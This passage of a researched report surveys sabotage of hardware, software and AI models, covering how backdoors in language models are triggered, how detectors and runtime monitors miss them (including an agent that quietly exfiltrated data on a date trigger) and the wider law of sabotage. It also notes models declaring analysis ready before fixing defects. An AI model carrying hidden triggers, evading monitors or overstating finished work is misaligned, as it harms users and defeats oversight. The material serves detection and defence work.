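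These results weaken Banerjee's argument that tampering with weights is easy to detect. He reasons that adding random noise to the weights would sharply raise the loss compared with saved versions of the model. That is probably right for crude noise, but small errors during training can change the weights without visibly raising the loss. Banerjee also suspects that hurried developers may skip even the simple comparison with saved versions.

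### Whether sabotage could pass for a bad chip

Real hardware faults behave much like sabotage with a hidden trigger. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. The fault also appeared only when the numbers in the calculation fell within certain ranges.

Standard tests miss many of these chips. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and reported that synthetic stress tests missed more than 60 percent of defective devices. Lei and colleagues, also working with ByteDance, report that offline diagnostic tools catch about 70 percent, but these tests are more thorough and take hours per GPU. A chip can also pass a test on delivery and develop a fault later, since 40 percent of the faults that Zheng and colleagues tracked emerged around a year after installation.

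Zheng and colleagues describe ten training runs that began from the same saved model. The loss jumped in some runs and not in others, and at different points each time. Engineers usually blame software for problems like this and can spend days or weeks looking for a bug that does not exist. A saboteur could delay a rival just by causing that search.

Counting incidents would not reveal a careful saboteur who caused only one a month. At ByteDance's rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have about 3.7 accidental incidents in 30 days, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about two.

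However, a saboteur who altered only a few chips could do only limited damage. All the faults Lei and colleagues found recurred on the same devices, and operators now look for and remove such devices. Zheng and colleagues' system replays the suspicious calculation on healthy GPUs and can usually restart training within an hour. It would remove a sabotaged chip just as it removes a worn-out one, even if nobody realized the fault was deliberate.

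Altering every chip, or a software library they all share, would defeat this comparison because all the machines would produce the same wrong answer. But it would require access to the design or to the whole cluster, and the errors would no longer look like the fault of one bad chip. Sabotage is therefore easiest to pass off as an accident when it is small enough for ordinary maintenance to fix. The researchers attribute the faults they studied to defects and wear, and no public evidence connects any of those faults to sabotage.

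### Suspect power equipment

A saboteur can also stop a data center by cutting its power or cooling. In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had taken apart Chinese-made solar inverters and found communication devices that the product documents did not list. Inverters turn direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. The experts had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Such a radio could let someone bypass the owner's firewall and reach the equipment.

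Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who did not say how many units the experts had examined or name the manufacturers, so no company had a specific accusation to answer. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims a smear and objected to stretching the idea of national security. The US Department of Energy said that such functions might not be malicious, but that manufacturers often failed to document them and buyers needed to know what they were getting.

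A saboteur could use a hidden radio, but so could a manufacturer that wanted to collect maintenance data or build one circuit board for several markets. Without a published analysis of what the radios could do, the report is better evidence of poor disclosure than of planned sabotage. A saboteur may not need a hidden radio, since the shutdown of Deye's inverters in 2024 showed that ordinary authorization software can disable equipment in people's homes.

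Data centers have the same kind of equipment in their backup power supplies, which use batteries and inverters to keep servers running until the generators start. An attacker who disabled these supplies during a grid failure could interrupt a training run. But developers save copies of a model during training, so they would lose only the work done since the last copy. The losses would be greater if the attack also damaged equipment that was hard to replace.

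The American consultancy Gladstone AI warned in a 2025 report that if China thought the United States was close to building AI far more capable than people, delivery times for Chinese generators and transformers would "start to lengthen mysteriously", as quoted in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. The report deals mainly with Chinese espionage, attacks on data centers and the theft of model weights. Withholding spare parts is closer to an undeclared export ban than to covert sabotage, though it would make the damage from sabotage last longer. The prediction would be hard to test, because heavy demand can lengthen delivery times too.

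Governments have started to set rules. In 2024, Lithuania passed a law to block Chinese remote access to larger solar, wind and battery installations. According to Eclypsium's *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure*, which promotes the company's products, a June 2026 US presidential memorandum requires security agencies to ensure that no foreign adversary or company can, without authorization, disable or alter AI systems that the military depends on.

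### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They predict that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain dominance through AI before it succeeded, and that this prospect would deter every state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

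They describe a series of increasingly serious actions. States would begin with espionage, then secretly tamper with a rival's model weights, training data or chip factories, or quietly degrade its training runs. The authors cite Stuxnet as a precedent. If covert methods failed, states could openly launch cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems, and after that bomb data centers or threaten the rival's other assets. The authors think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

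A simple calculation shows how much deterrence depends on the upper part of the ladder. Suppose dominance is worth 100 times what the AI project costs. If sabotage only makes the project fail, a state that weighs costs against expected gains should go ahead unless the sabotage is at least 99 percent likely to succeed. The evidence from Natanz and from faulty chips suggests that covert sabotage is far less reliable than that. If failure also brings a punishment whose harm equals the value of dominance, about a 50 percent chance of successful sabotage is enough to deter the state. Most of the deterrence then comes from the threat of punishment, which is also the part most likely to start a war.

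The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can't reliably see how close a rival is to such a breakthrough. A state that counted chips and data centers would miss a sudden improvement in algorithms, and one that misread the signs might attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect spies and hackers to gather much of this information, and they propose inspections that use AI to reduce false alarms. Spying on AI companies may well be easier than spying on a nuclear weapons program was, but a government couldn't learn from it how well an untested method would work.

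Attribution is an even greater problem for the covert steps. Engineers whose training run went wrong would probably suspect their software and then a bad GPU. They would fix the problem and continue, and the attack would not deter their government, which would not know about it. If the attacker admitted the sabotage, the victim could repair the damage and would know whom to retaliate against. The paper proposes making every state's readiness to sabotage common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack and overreacts. But a government that expected sabotage might also suspect it when there was none. At ByteDance's rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have an accidental fault about every 19 hours.

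Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Each side would have reason to act early, before the other could protect or disperse its data centers. To limit the danger, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree in advance on what each step of the ladder means and to build data centers far from cities. That distance would save lives if the data centers were bombed, but it would also make states more willing to consider bombing them.

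Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja later defended the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Calling MAIM the best option is a weaker claim than calling it safe, and easier to defend. A state that believed its rival was about to gain permanent dominance would probably consider sabotage even without a doctrine for it. Agreeing on limits beforehand could make that crisis less dangerous, even if covert sabotage is too unreliable to prevent it.

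## How hidden sabotage is detected and why it is missed

A test exposes hidden sabotage only if it sets off the trigger and somebody recognizes the result as wrong. A rare trigger may never come up in testing, and a subtle payload can go unnoticed even when it runs.

### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose a trigger occurs in a fraction *p* of all possible inputs, and an engineer runs *N* tests on inputs chosen at random. The chance that every test misses the trigger is (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million, 100,000 tests have about a 10 percent chance of finding the trigger. A 95 percent chance would require about three million tests.

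The saboteur chooses *p*, the probability that an input triggers the sabotage, and can easily lower it by adding conditions. If a trigger needs two unrelated conditions, each true of one input in a thousand, both hold for only one input in a million. A third such condition makes it one in a billion, and the engineer then needs a thousand times as many tests to have the same chance of triggering the sabotage.

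Engineers can do better than random testing when they can guess where to look. For example, setting a computer's clock forward would expose sabotage triggered by the date alone, as in most of the malicious NuGet packages. Anyone running the detonation simulations that fast16 targeted would have triggered its sabotage routinely, but they had no correct results to compare with their own.

A buyer inspecting hardware has to decide how many units to open. If a saboteur has altered 10 of 10,000 servers, opening 300 at random gives about a 26 percent chance of finding at least one altered server. A 95 percent chance would require opening about 2,600. These figures assume that the inspector always recognizes an altered server. An inspector who recognizes only half of them would have about a 14 percent chance after opening 300. If the saboteur has altered every server, opening one is enough, provided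 the inspector knows what an unaltered server looks like.

### Comparing, recalculating and taking apart

An inspector with a trusted sample can compare a suspect product with it instead of searching for faults, as Dragon Sector did with the Polish trains. This fails if the maker corrupted the design, because the sample will have the same flaw. Differences can also be harmless. Electronics makers sometimes change suppliers for small parts during production, so an unfamiliar component on a circuit board may be an ordinary substitute.

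Recalculating a result on another machine exposes sabotage only if the second calculation isn't altered in the same way, which is why fast16 spread to neighboring machines. The second machine can be much slower, because checking an answer often takes less work than finding it. AI chips spend much of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check such a product, *A* × *B* = *C*, without repeating the multiplication. The checker picks a random column of zeros and ones, *r*, and compares *A* × (*B* × *r*) with *C* × *r*.

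A wrong *C* passes this check at most half the time, so it would pass 20 rounds at most about once in a million tries. Multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and columns the ordinary way takes about a trillion steps, while 20 rounds of checking take about 6 billion. But chips round their results, so the checker has to tolerate small differences, and a saboteur could hide an error within that tolerance.

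Reverse engineering means examining a finished product to work out how it operates. For software, the analyst translates machine code back into something readable and traces what each part does. This can reveal a trigger that testing would almost never hit, because the code has to contain the condition that sets it off. But the analyst needs the code that actually ran. Stuxnet hid its changes from anyone using an infected computer, and fast16 left the program file on the disk untouched. The analyst also needs to know what the product should do. Swiss army specialists took years to get a suspect Crypto machine and still could not tell whether anyone had tampered with it.

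### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's answer

Users who have a program's source code can read that instead, but they then have to trust the compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained the danger in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler that added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have spotted this, so he added a second alteration, which made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source code. The source code of both programs would be clean, but the compiled login program would still have a backdoor.

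Reproducible builds are a partial defense. In a reproducible build, the same source code and tools always produce the same file, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often differ because they record details such as the time. Once developers remove those differences, several people can build the program separately and compare the results. This would help against an attack like the one on the American software company SolarWinds, discovered in 2020, in which intruders swapped a source file while the company's server was building an update. A second build on a clean machine would have produced a different file. But if everyone builds with Thompson's altered compiler, the comparison will miss the backdoor because every file will contain it.

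David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, published an answer in 2005 and expanded it in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. His method, diverse double-compiling, requires a second compiler from an unrelated source. Suppose *A* is the suspect compiler, which its makers built by having it compile its own source code, *S*. The checker takes three steps:

1. Compile *S* with the second compiler. This gives a new compiler that should behave like a clean *A*, although its machine code is different because another tool produced it.
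2. Compile *S* again with this new compiler.
3. Compare the result with *A*, bit for bit.

Two compilers that behave identically should produce identical files from the same source code, so a clean *A* will match. If *A* contains Thompson's alteration, it will not match, because neither *S* nor the second compiler would have added the alteration to the rebuilt file. The second compiler can be slow or have unrelated flaws, as long as it does not contain a matching attack. The method also requires repeatable compilation. A match shows only that *A* corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to check that code for a backdoor its authors wrote into it.

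For an AI model, the nearest equivalent would be to repeat the training and compare the weights. That would require the original data, the same software, and hardware that calculates exactly the same way, and it would mean paying to train a large model twice. Even a perfect match would not rule out poisoned documents in the training data.

### Signatures and attestation

A digital signature shows that someone with the right secret key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. Like a matching hash, it gives no protection if the file was already compromised when it was approved. Anyone who steals the key can also sign any file, as Stuxnet's creators showed by misusing two companies' certificates.

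Hardware attestation applies the same idea to a running machine. As the machine starts, each piece of software logs the hash of the next piece before running it, and later software cannot erase earlier entries. A remote checker then sends a random number, as in the location checks on AI chips, so that an attacker cannot replay an old answer. A chip in the machine signs the number and the log together, using a secret key that the manufacturer installed. The checker compares the logged hashes with a list of approved ones.

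The log records only what the machine loaded, so it could miss an attack like Eclypsium's on weights already in memory. The checker also has to trust whoever made the chip and installed the key. A data center can use attestation to catch a technician who replaced the firmware, but a Chinese company that suspected Nvidia would gain little from a report signed with a key that Nvidia installed.

### The TrojAI program

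Buyers of AI models can usually examine only the finished weights. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began the TrojAI program in 2020 to find backdoors under those conditions. Evaluators trained collections of clean and backdoored models, kept some of them secret, and ran competing teams' detectors on them.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main approaches to detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast but works best on small models, and when the detector has similar models to learn from. Trigger inversion runs the model and works backward, searching for a small input pattern that forces a suspicious output. It needs far more computing power but did better as the models grew.

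The program scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In tests on image classifiers, language models and other systems, the trigger inversion methods scored between 0.61 and 1.00. The shares of backdoors caught and clean models wrongly flagged depend on how suspicious a model must look before the user rejects it, so an AUC alone does not give a detection rate.

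BAIT, a tool from a team that included Purdue University, scored a perfect 1.00 on large language models. It searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to give one fixed sentence when triggered, each word of that sentence makes the next much easier to predict than usual, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every word in the vocabulary as the first word and looks for a chain of such predictable words, so it has tens of thousands of starting points to check instead of trillions of possible trigger phrases. In the team's own tests on 125 models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT averaged 0.98, while older methods averaged 0.61.

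This shortcut depends on the planted answer being a fixed sentence, and a model that writes insecure code differently each time has no such sentence to find. The backdoors in the competition also worked more than 95 percent of the time. Four detectors had earned perfect scores there, but when evaluators tried them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their performance varied widely and at worst fell to about the level of guessing. The effect was much milder in an earlier group of smaller language models, where performance typically dropped by less than 0.05. Still, a saboteur who can accept occasional success has a reason to plant a weaker backdoor.

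Another reason false alarms were a persistent problem is that models can learn triggers nobody planted. If a model learns from its training pictures that cows stand on grass, for example, a patch of grass can act like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans". An attacker can exploit them, so a detector that flags one has found a real weakness, but not proof of sabotage.

The same report calls large language models a "security crisis" and traditional detection methods obsolete, despite BAIT's perfect score. That score came from a competition that used fixed phrases as triggers, and the program did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters. The program's results are good evidence that detectors can find simple backdoors in models of that size, but weak evidence that they can find backdoors triggered by a subject or the course of a conversation in models 50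 or 100 times larger.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight language models that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger. A poisoned model may memorize some of the examples that taught it the backdoor, so the scanner has the model generate text and looks for possible triggers in it. It then checks these candidates for signs of a trigger's effect on the model's internal behavior. Microsoft said the scanner had a low false-alarm rate, according to The Hacker News (2026).

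*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 percent) with backdoors trained to produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. For backdoors that made models write insecure code, it recovered a working trigger in most of six models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

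Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5 percent of the time. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal when backdoors are rare. Suppose a company scans 10,000 downloaded models, 10 of which have backdoors. A scanner that catches 88 percent of backdoors and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean models would flag about 9 backdoored models and 100 clean ones.

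A scanner can also catch every backdoor in a test and still be of little use. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports on a scanner that identified all three backdoored models, which had tried to run a program or download a file in a sealed test environment. But it also marked all five clean models as suspicious, so a buyer could not have used it to clear any of them.

Microsoft's method depends on the trigger leaking into the model's ordinary output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a model with a hidden backdoor about Harry Potter. The model generated 512 texts without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. Even that text would not have activated it. The paper's own measure, which compares the internal activity of two models, did distinguish this text from the rest.

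Scanners can find a backdoor more easily if approximate triggers also activate it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute trigger words also produced harmful answers and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. This makes *p* in the earlier arithmetic larger than the saboteur intended. Souly and colleagues, however, had found that phrases resembling their trigger seldom worked. The difference may come from how each group trained its models, and a saboteur can train a model to ignore approximate triggers.

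### Watching a model while it runs

A buyer who cannot find a backdoor's trigger in advance can monitor the model in use and try to detect when it responds to the trigger. One way to do this is with a probe, a simple formula that classifies a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing an input, as normal or suspicious. To build one for TrojAI, researchers averaged the activations on inputs that set off a backdoor, did the same for harmless inputs, and used the difference between the averages. The best probe for each backdoor had an AUC of 0.935 on average.

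These researchers already knew the triggers, but a buyer would not. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites more encouraging work in which probes built from generic examples, without the trigger, scored above 0.99 on models with backdoors researchers had planted. Detection also depends on how the saboteur trains the model. In TrojAI, probes averaged 0.998 if the planted answer came right after the trigger in training, but 0.865 if it could come anywhere later.

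Detecting a trigger and stopping its effect are separate problems. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some patterns in the activations separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but suppressing them didn't necessarily stop the switch, which other patterns controlled. A monitor may therefore detect a trigger before anyone knows how to repair the model.

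Someone who reads only a model's answers can miss an attack. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent that sent data to an outsider whenever its instructions contained a date in 2026. The user received the same reply with or without the date. A monitor that checked every outgoing request could have caught the attack, because the agent had to make a request to send the data.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

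Some backdoors may be impossible to detect by any method that uses a realistic amount of computing. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved two results of this kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Both concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as approved and rejected loan applications.

One result shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor from a tester who can submit inputs but not examine the model's workings. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature encoded in tiny details of the input. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Nobody can forge a signature without the secret key, so a tester who lacks it cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. This works for any classifier and assumes only that secure digital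 signatures exist, as most of modern cryptography does. But somebody who could read the model's code might notice the signature check.

The other result holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower class of models. These models first combine the inputs using random numbers, and only the later part learns from data. A dishonest trainer draws those numbers from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. Nudging an input in that direction changes the answer. Distinguishing these numbers from honestly drawn ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The team also proved a similar result for a simple kind of neural network, under a different assumption.

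These proofs rule out a general test that would certify any model as clean, but some backdoors can still be detected, as BAIT showed. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models. It assumes that the attacker can hide signals in ordinary text without changing its apparent meaning. It also concerns models that a developer has deliberately scrambled, and companies do not normally scramble the weights they release.

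A user may be able to neutralize a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Shafi Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, 2024) shows how. In the simplest case, the correct answer is a linear function *f*, so *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) for any *r*. The user picks a random *r*, runs the model on *x* + *r* and *r* instead of the suspicious input *x*, and subtracts the second output from the first. If *r* varies widely enough, neither input still carries the trigger. A model that is wrong on 1 percent of random inputs would then give the user a wrong answer at most about 2 percent of the time. To reduce the error further, the user can repeat the process with new values of *r* and take the median answer.

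The defense works no matter how cleverly the attacker built the model, because it relies on the mathematical form of the correct answers. The researchers proved versions for linear functions, polynomials and one other class. The method does not carry over to chatbots, because no comparable rule links the answer to a chemistry question with the answers to two random questions.

The methods for removing backdoors from language models are only experimental. In the models researchers tested, one such method, targeted latent adversarial training, improved backdoor removal when the trigger was unknown. TrojAI's teams also reduced the effect of backdoors, but Reese and colleagues warn that a defender cannot be certain of having removed them completely.

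### AI models as malware analysts

Few people can do reverse engineering well, which limits how many suspicious files are examined. In July 2026, SentinelLABS published a test of whether AI models could repeat its analysis of fast16. An edited version, Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that five earlier models had failed to work out the malware on their own. At best they took it for a rootkit, software that hides an intruder's presence. As assistants, however, two of them had enabled a less experienced analyst to do three weeks of expert work in eight to ten hours.

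The new test had eight stages. A model started with the malware and a professional code-analysis program, without internet access, and had to label the code and recover the hidden parts. Researchers then gave it possible target programs, published reports with claims to check, and finally new evidence that might overturn its conclusions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sometimes worked for a day or two without stopping but never got past the first stage. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 went further but tended to declare work ready before fixing visible defects. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed all eight stages in each of its three runs. By September, two of six model families had finished, according to SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026).

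GPT-5.6 Sol made serious mistakes during its analysis. It proposed that fast16 might be a harmless compatibility tool because some of the malware's 101 rules matched PKPM and MOHID as well as LS-DYNA. It withdrew the idea after checking whether the matches added up to a meaningful set of changes in each program. They did in LS-DYNA, but in PKPM and MOHID they produced only scattered fragments. This is further evidence that PKPM and MOHID were never targets.

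The test shows that some models can carry out a long investigation under supervision. Researchers set the goals, decided when to release evidence and challenged weak work. They ran each model only a few times. Reports on fast16 had been public since April, so a newer model might have learned about it in training, though it still had to tie its findings to specific places in the code. SentinelOne also takes part in OpenAI's cyber defense program, according to IT Brief UK, so it has some interest in a good result for OpenAI.

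All the models were also given the file to examine. Finding an unknown backdoor is harder. The software company Quesma asked AI agents to look for backdoors in compiled programs. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, found fairly obvious backdoors 49 percent of the time, and most models often flagged clean programs. Columbia DAPLab's *SRE-Bench* tests reverse engineering on private programs with defenses against analysis, and the strongest agent tested fully solved 31.5 percent of them.

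AI can already help analyze files that other tools overlook. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes an agent that analyzed a piece of malware most major security products were not flagging. The agent's account agreed with a published human analysis of a related sample. Inexpensive analysis like this might have brought fast16 to someone's attention sooner.

### What exposed the known cases

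| Case | Exposed by | How |
|---|---|---|
| Altered goods for Line X | Insider | Participants in the program wrote about it |
| Tampered computers in the Soviet Union | Inspection | Soviet security services found added electronics and hidden functions |
| Crypto AG | Insider, then leak | Employees raised suspicions, and leaked histories later confirmed the ownership |
| Flawed nuclear plans for Iran | Leak | A reporter's book described the operation |
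| Damaged vacuum pumps | Inspection | IAEA inspectors reportedly found them |
| Stuxnet | Inspection | An antivirus company found the later version, which led analysts to the earlier one |
| fast16 | Inspection, helped by a leak | Researchers looking for old malware connected a file to a leaked NSA list |
| Newag trains (the company denies sabotage) | Malfunction | Trains would not start, and the workshop hired researchers |
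| Malicious NuGet packages | Inspection | A security company found them in a public library |
| Hezbollah's pagers | Malfunction | They exploded |

The table leaves out undiscovered cases, so it cannot show how often each method succeeds. It probably also makes sabotage look cruder than it is. Suppose that 10 of 20 crude operations were discovered, but only 4 of 80 careful ones. People who knew only about the discovered operations might conclude that most saboteurs are careless.

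## The law and ethics of sabotaging exports

On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to Hezbollah exploded across Lebanon and parts of Syria. Hezbollah is an armed group that is also a Lebanese political party and runs hospitals and welfare services. Its walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Israel had rigged the devices and sold them to Hezbollah through front companies. In most earlier cases, the saboteurs wanted to ruin machines or research, or to read messages, but these devices were weapons aimed at their users.

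### How the devices reached Hezbollah

Two retired agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, described the sale in CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*, wearing masks and using false names. By their account, Hezbollah bought more than 16,000 rigged walkie-talkies, and some lay dormant for ten years. Mossad began work on the pagers in 2022. It had learned that Hezbollah bought its pagers from Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, so it set up shell companies to license the brand. It then advertised its own model with fake testimonials and hired the saleswoman Hezbollah usually dealt with, who did not know whom she was working for. When other customers asked for the pagers, Mossad quoted prices high enough to put them off.

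Gold Apollo said it had only licensed its trademark and had no part in designing or making the pagers, Fortune (2024) reported. The licensee was BAC Consulting in Budapest. DW cited a Hungarian report that a Bulgarian firm, Norta Global, had supplied the pagers, although BAC signed the contract. The exact chain of companies remains uncertain. Israel's responsibility is clear because Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's spokesperson said two months after the attacks that Netanyahu had approved them, according to StratNews Global's *One Year On, Lebanese Survivors Of Israel's Pager Attack Fight For Recovery*.

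Death counts differ mainly for the second day. Most sources agree that 12 people, including two children, died on the first day. For the second, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported at least 20 deaths soon afterward. Later figures from Lebanon's health ministry were higher. *Survivors of Israel's pager attack on Hezbollah last year struggle to recover* (Mroue and El Deeb, 2025) gives at least 25, and The New Arab's *One year after deadly pager blasts, Hezbollah still reeling* gives 30. Some of the wounded may have died in the meantime. Estimates of the wounded range from about 3,000 to more than 3,500. *Pager Explosion in Beirut*, a medical journal article, reports that almost two-thirds of those hurt on the first day needed surgery on the face, eyes or hands.

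Hezbollah has acknowledged that most of the dead and wounded were its fighters or personnel, but it won't say how many were civilians. "Personnel" can include people like Mohammed Nasser al-Din, who managed medical equipment at a Hezbollah hospital and lost an eye. Relatives were hurt too. Hussein Dheini, who was 12 when Mroue and El Deeb interviewed him, lost an eye after picking up his father's pager.

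### The ban on disguised booby-traps

Amended Protocol II is a 1996 treaty on mines, booby-traps and similar devices. Its 107 parties include Israel, Lebanon and the United States, according to the United Nations' *Final document* (2025). Article 7(2) prohibits booby-traps and other devices "in the form of apparently harmless portable objects" if they are "specifically designed and constructed to contain explosive material". The ban has no exception for attacks on fighters, so if it covers the pagers, it covers even those that fighters were holding.

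The American lawyer Brian Finucane argued in Just Security that there was a strong basis for finding that Israel violated Article 7(2). The United States reads the article as a ban on mass-produced traps, such as the exploding tobacco pipes that Japan made in the Second World War, but not on traps that soldiers improvise in the field. Israel's devices would violate the article even on this narrow reading, because Israel made thousands of them in a project lasting years.

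A defender could object that the pagers were not booby-traps because Israel detonated them remotely, rather than the victims triggering them. Finucane replied that, under the treaty, a booby-trap need only work unexpectedly "when" a person performs an apparently safe act. Carrying a pager is such an act, whether or not it sets off the explosion. William Boothby, a retired legal officer of the Royal Air Force, also thought the ban applied, but he called his view provisional in Articles of War's *Exploding Pagers and the Law* (2024), which he wrote the day after the first explosions.

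The Israeli law professors Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany make the best case that Article 7(2) does not ban every disguised device, in Articles of War's *Well, it Depends* (2024). They read "harmless" as meaning that an object has no military use, so a fighter's pager would not count as harmless. They cite an early draft by France, Britain and two other countries that exempted military equipment. They also point out that Article 7(1) lists things nobody may booby-trap, such as toys and medical facilities. Most of that list would be unnecessary if Article 7(2) already banned every disguised device.

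The draft is weak support because the final treaty has no such exemption, which suggests that the negotiators considered one and did not adopt it. Boothby answers the point about the list by reading Article 7(1) as covering traps attached to existing objects and Article 7(2) as covering traps made to look like harmless objects. On this reading, both paragraphs have a purpose, and the pagers fall under the second, since the former agents said that Mossad manufactured them itself.

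Laurie Blank, an American specialist in the law of war, thought the attack "most likely lawful", according to Lincoln Daily News' *Did Middle East device attack violate international law?*. She reasoned that armies may use booby-traps against enemy forces in or near a military objective. That argument would help Israel under Article 7(3), which limits the use of traps in towns, but Article 7(2) has no such exception. In November 2025, Ireland told the treaty's other parties that the attack was an apparent violation of Article 7(2), a view the treaty's text supports (Ireland, 2025).

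### Fighters, civilians and expected harm

The law of war also requires distinction, meaning that an army may attack only fighters and military objects. Cohen and Shany argued that the pagers were military communications equipment. Hezbollah had about 30,000 fighters and had received only about 5,000 new pagers, so it presumably gave them to the people its commanders most needed to reach. Boothby thought planners could reasonably assume that pagers issued for military purposes would be with their military users. But he added that members of Hezbollah with purely political, diplomatic or administrative jobs were civilians.

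The dispute is therefore about how Hezbollah distributed the pagers. Israeli security officials said the pagers were sold exclusively to Hezbollah members, but a hospital technician can work for Hezbollah without being a fighter. Hezbollah said they belonged to employees of its "various" units and institutions. Amnesty International (2024) argued that the planners could not verify whether only fighters had the devices or who would be near them. Israel could have a good answer if its intelligence showed who held the pagers, but it has published no such evidence.

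Even an attack on a lawful target must be proportionate, meaning that the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Cohen and Shany imagined a case in which Israel knew that civilians had 5 to 10 percent of the pagers but not which ones. With 5,000 pagers, that would be 250 to 500 civilians. They compared this to firing missiles with a known error rate, which the law does not forbid just because some will miss.

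The comparison works better for proportionality, where expected civilian harm counts whatever its cause, than for distinction. A pager that explodes in a nurse's hand has worked as designed, unlike a missile that malfunctions and misses its target. The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumed percentage of pagers held by civilians. At 30 percent, 1,500 civilians would have been in danger.

In October 2024, Cohen and Shany knew of no reports of harm to anyone not holding or carrying a pager. Zainab Mustarah, one of the wounded, has since told Reuters that a relative's pager exploded without her touching it. Cohen and Shany also suggested that a civilian who picked up a beeping pager should not have been reading the message. This argument is weak when the civilian is a child, and survivors told Mroue and El Deeb that the pagers exploded whether or not anyone pressed a button.

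Their strongest point is that air strikes would probably have killed more bystanders, because Hezbollah's commanders lived and worked among civilians. CBS News also reviewed several videos in which people standing beside a victim were unhurt. The attack may therefore have been proportionate, but outsiders cannot judge that without knowing who had the pagers and what the planners believed. The objection under Article 7(2) is stronger because it depends on neither fact.

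No international court is likely to rule on whether the attack on Hezbollah's devices broke international humanitarian law. L'Orient Today's *Is the attack on Hezbollah's devices a violation of international humanitarian law?* quotes a lawyer who saw no basis for taking the case to the International Court of Justice. Neither Israel nor Lebanon belongs to the International Criminal Court. Finucane noted that American courts can try foreigners for violating the Protocol if they enter the United States, but only for willfully killing or seriously injuring civilians.

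### Sabotage in peacetime

Most of the states in the earlier cases were not openly at war with each other. The law of war permits attacks on military targets, but a state cannot rely on that permission in peacetime. No general treaty deals with defective exports, so lawyers have to apply broader rules.

The most serious legal limit on sabotage is the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. UN members agree that the Charter applies to computer operations, according to Digital Watch's *OEWG 2019-2021 final substantive report*. To decide whether an operation counts as force, lawyers commonly ask whether its scale and effects resemble those of a conventional attack. Stuxnet is a strong candidate because it probably broke centrifuges. A pipeline explosion would be another, if American software had really caused it. A weakened cipher machine would not qualify because the machine itself breaks nothing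 and physically hurts nobody. The fast16 malware is harder to classify because it falsified calculations, and no one has shown that physical damage followed.

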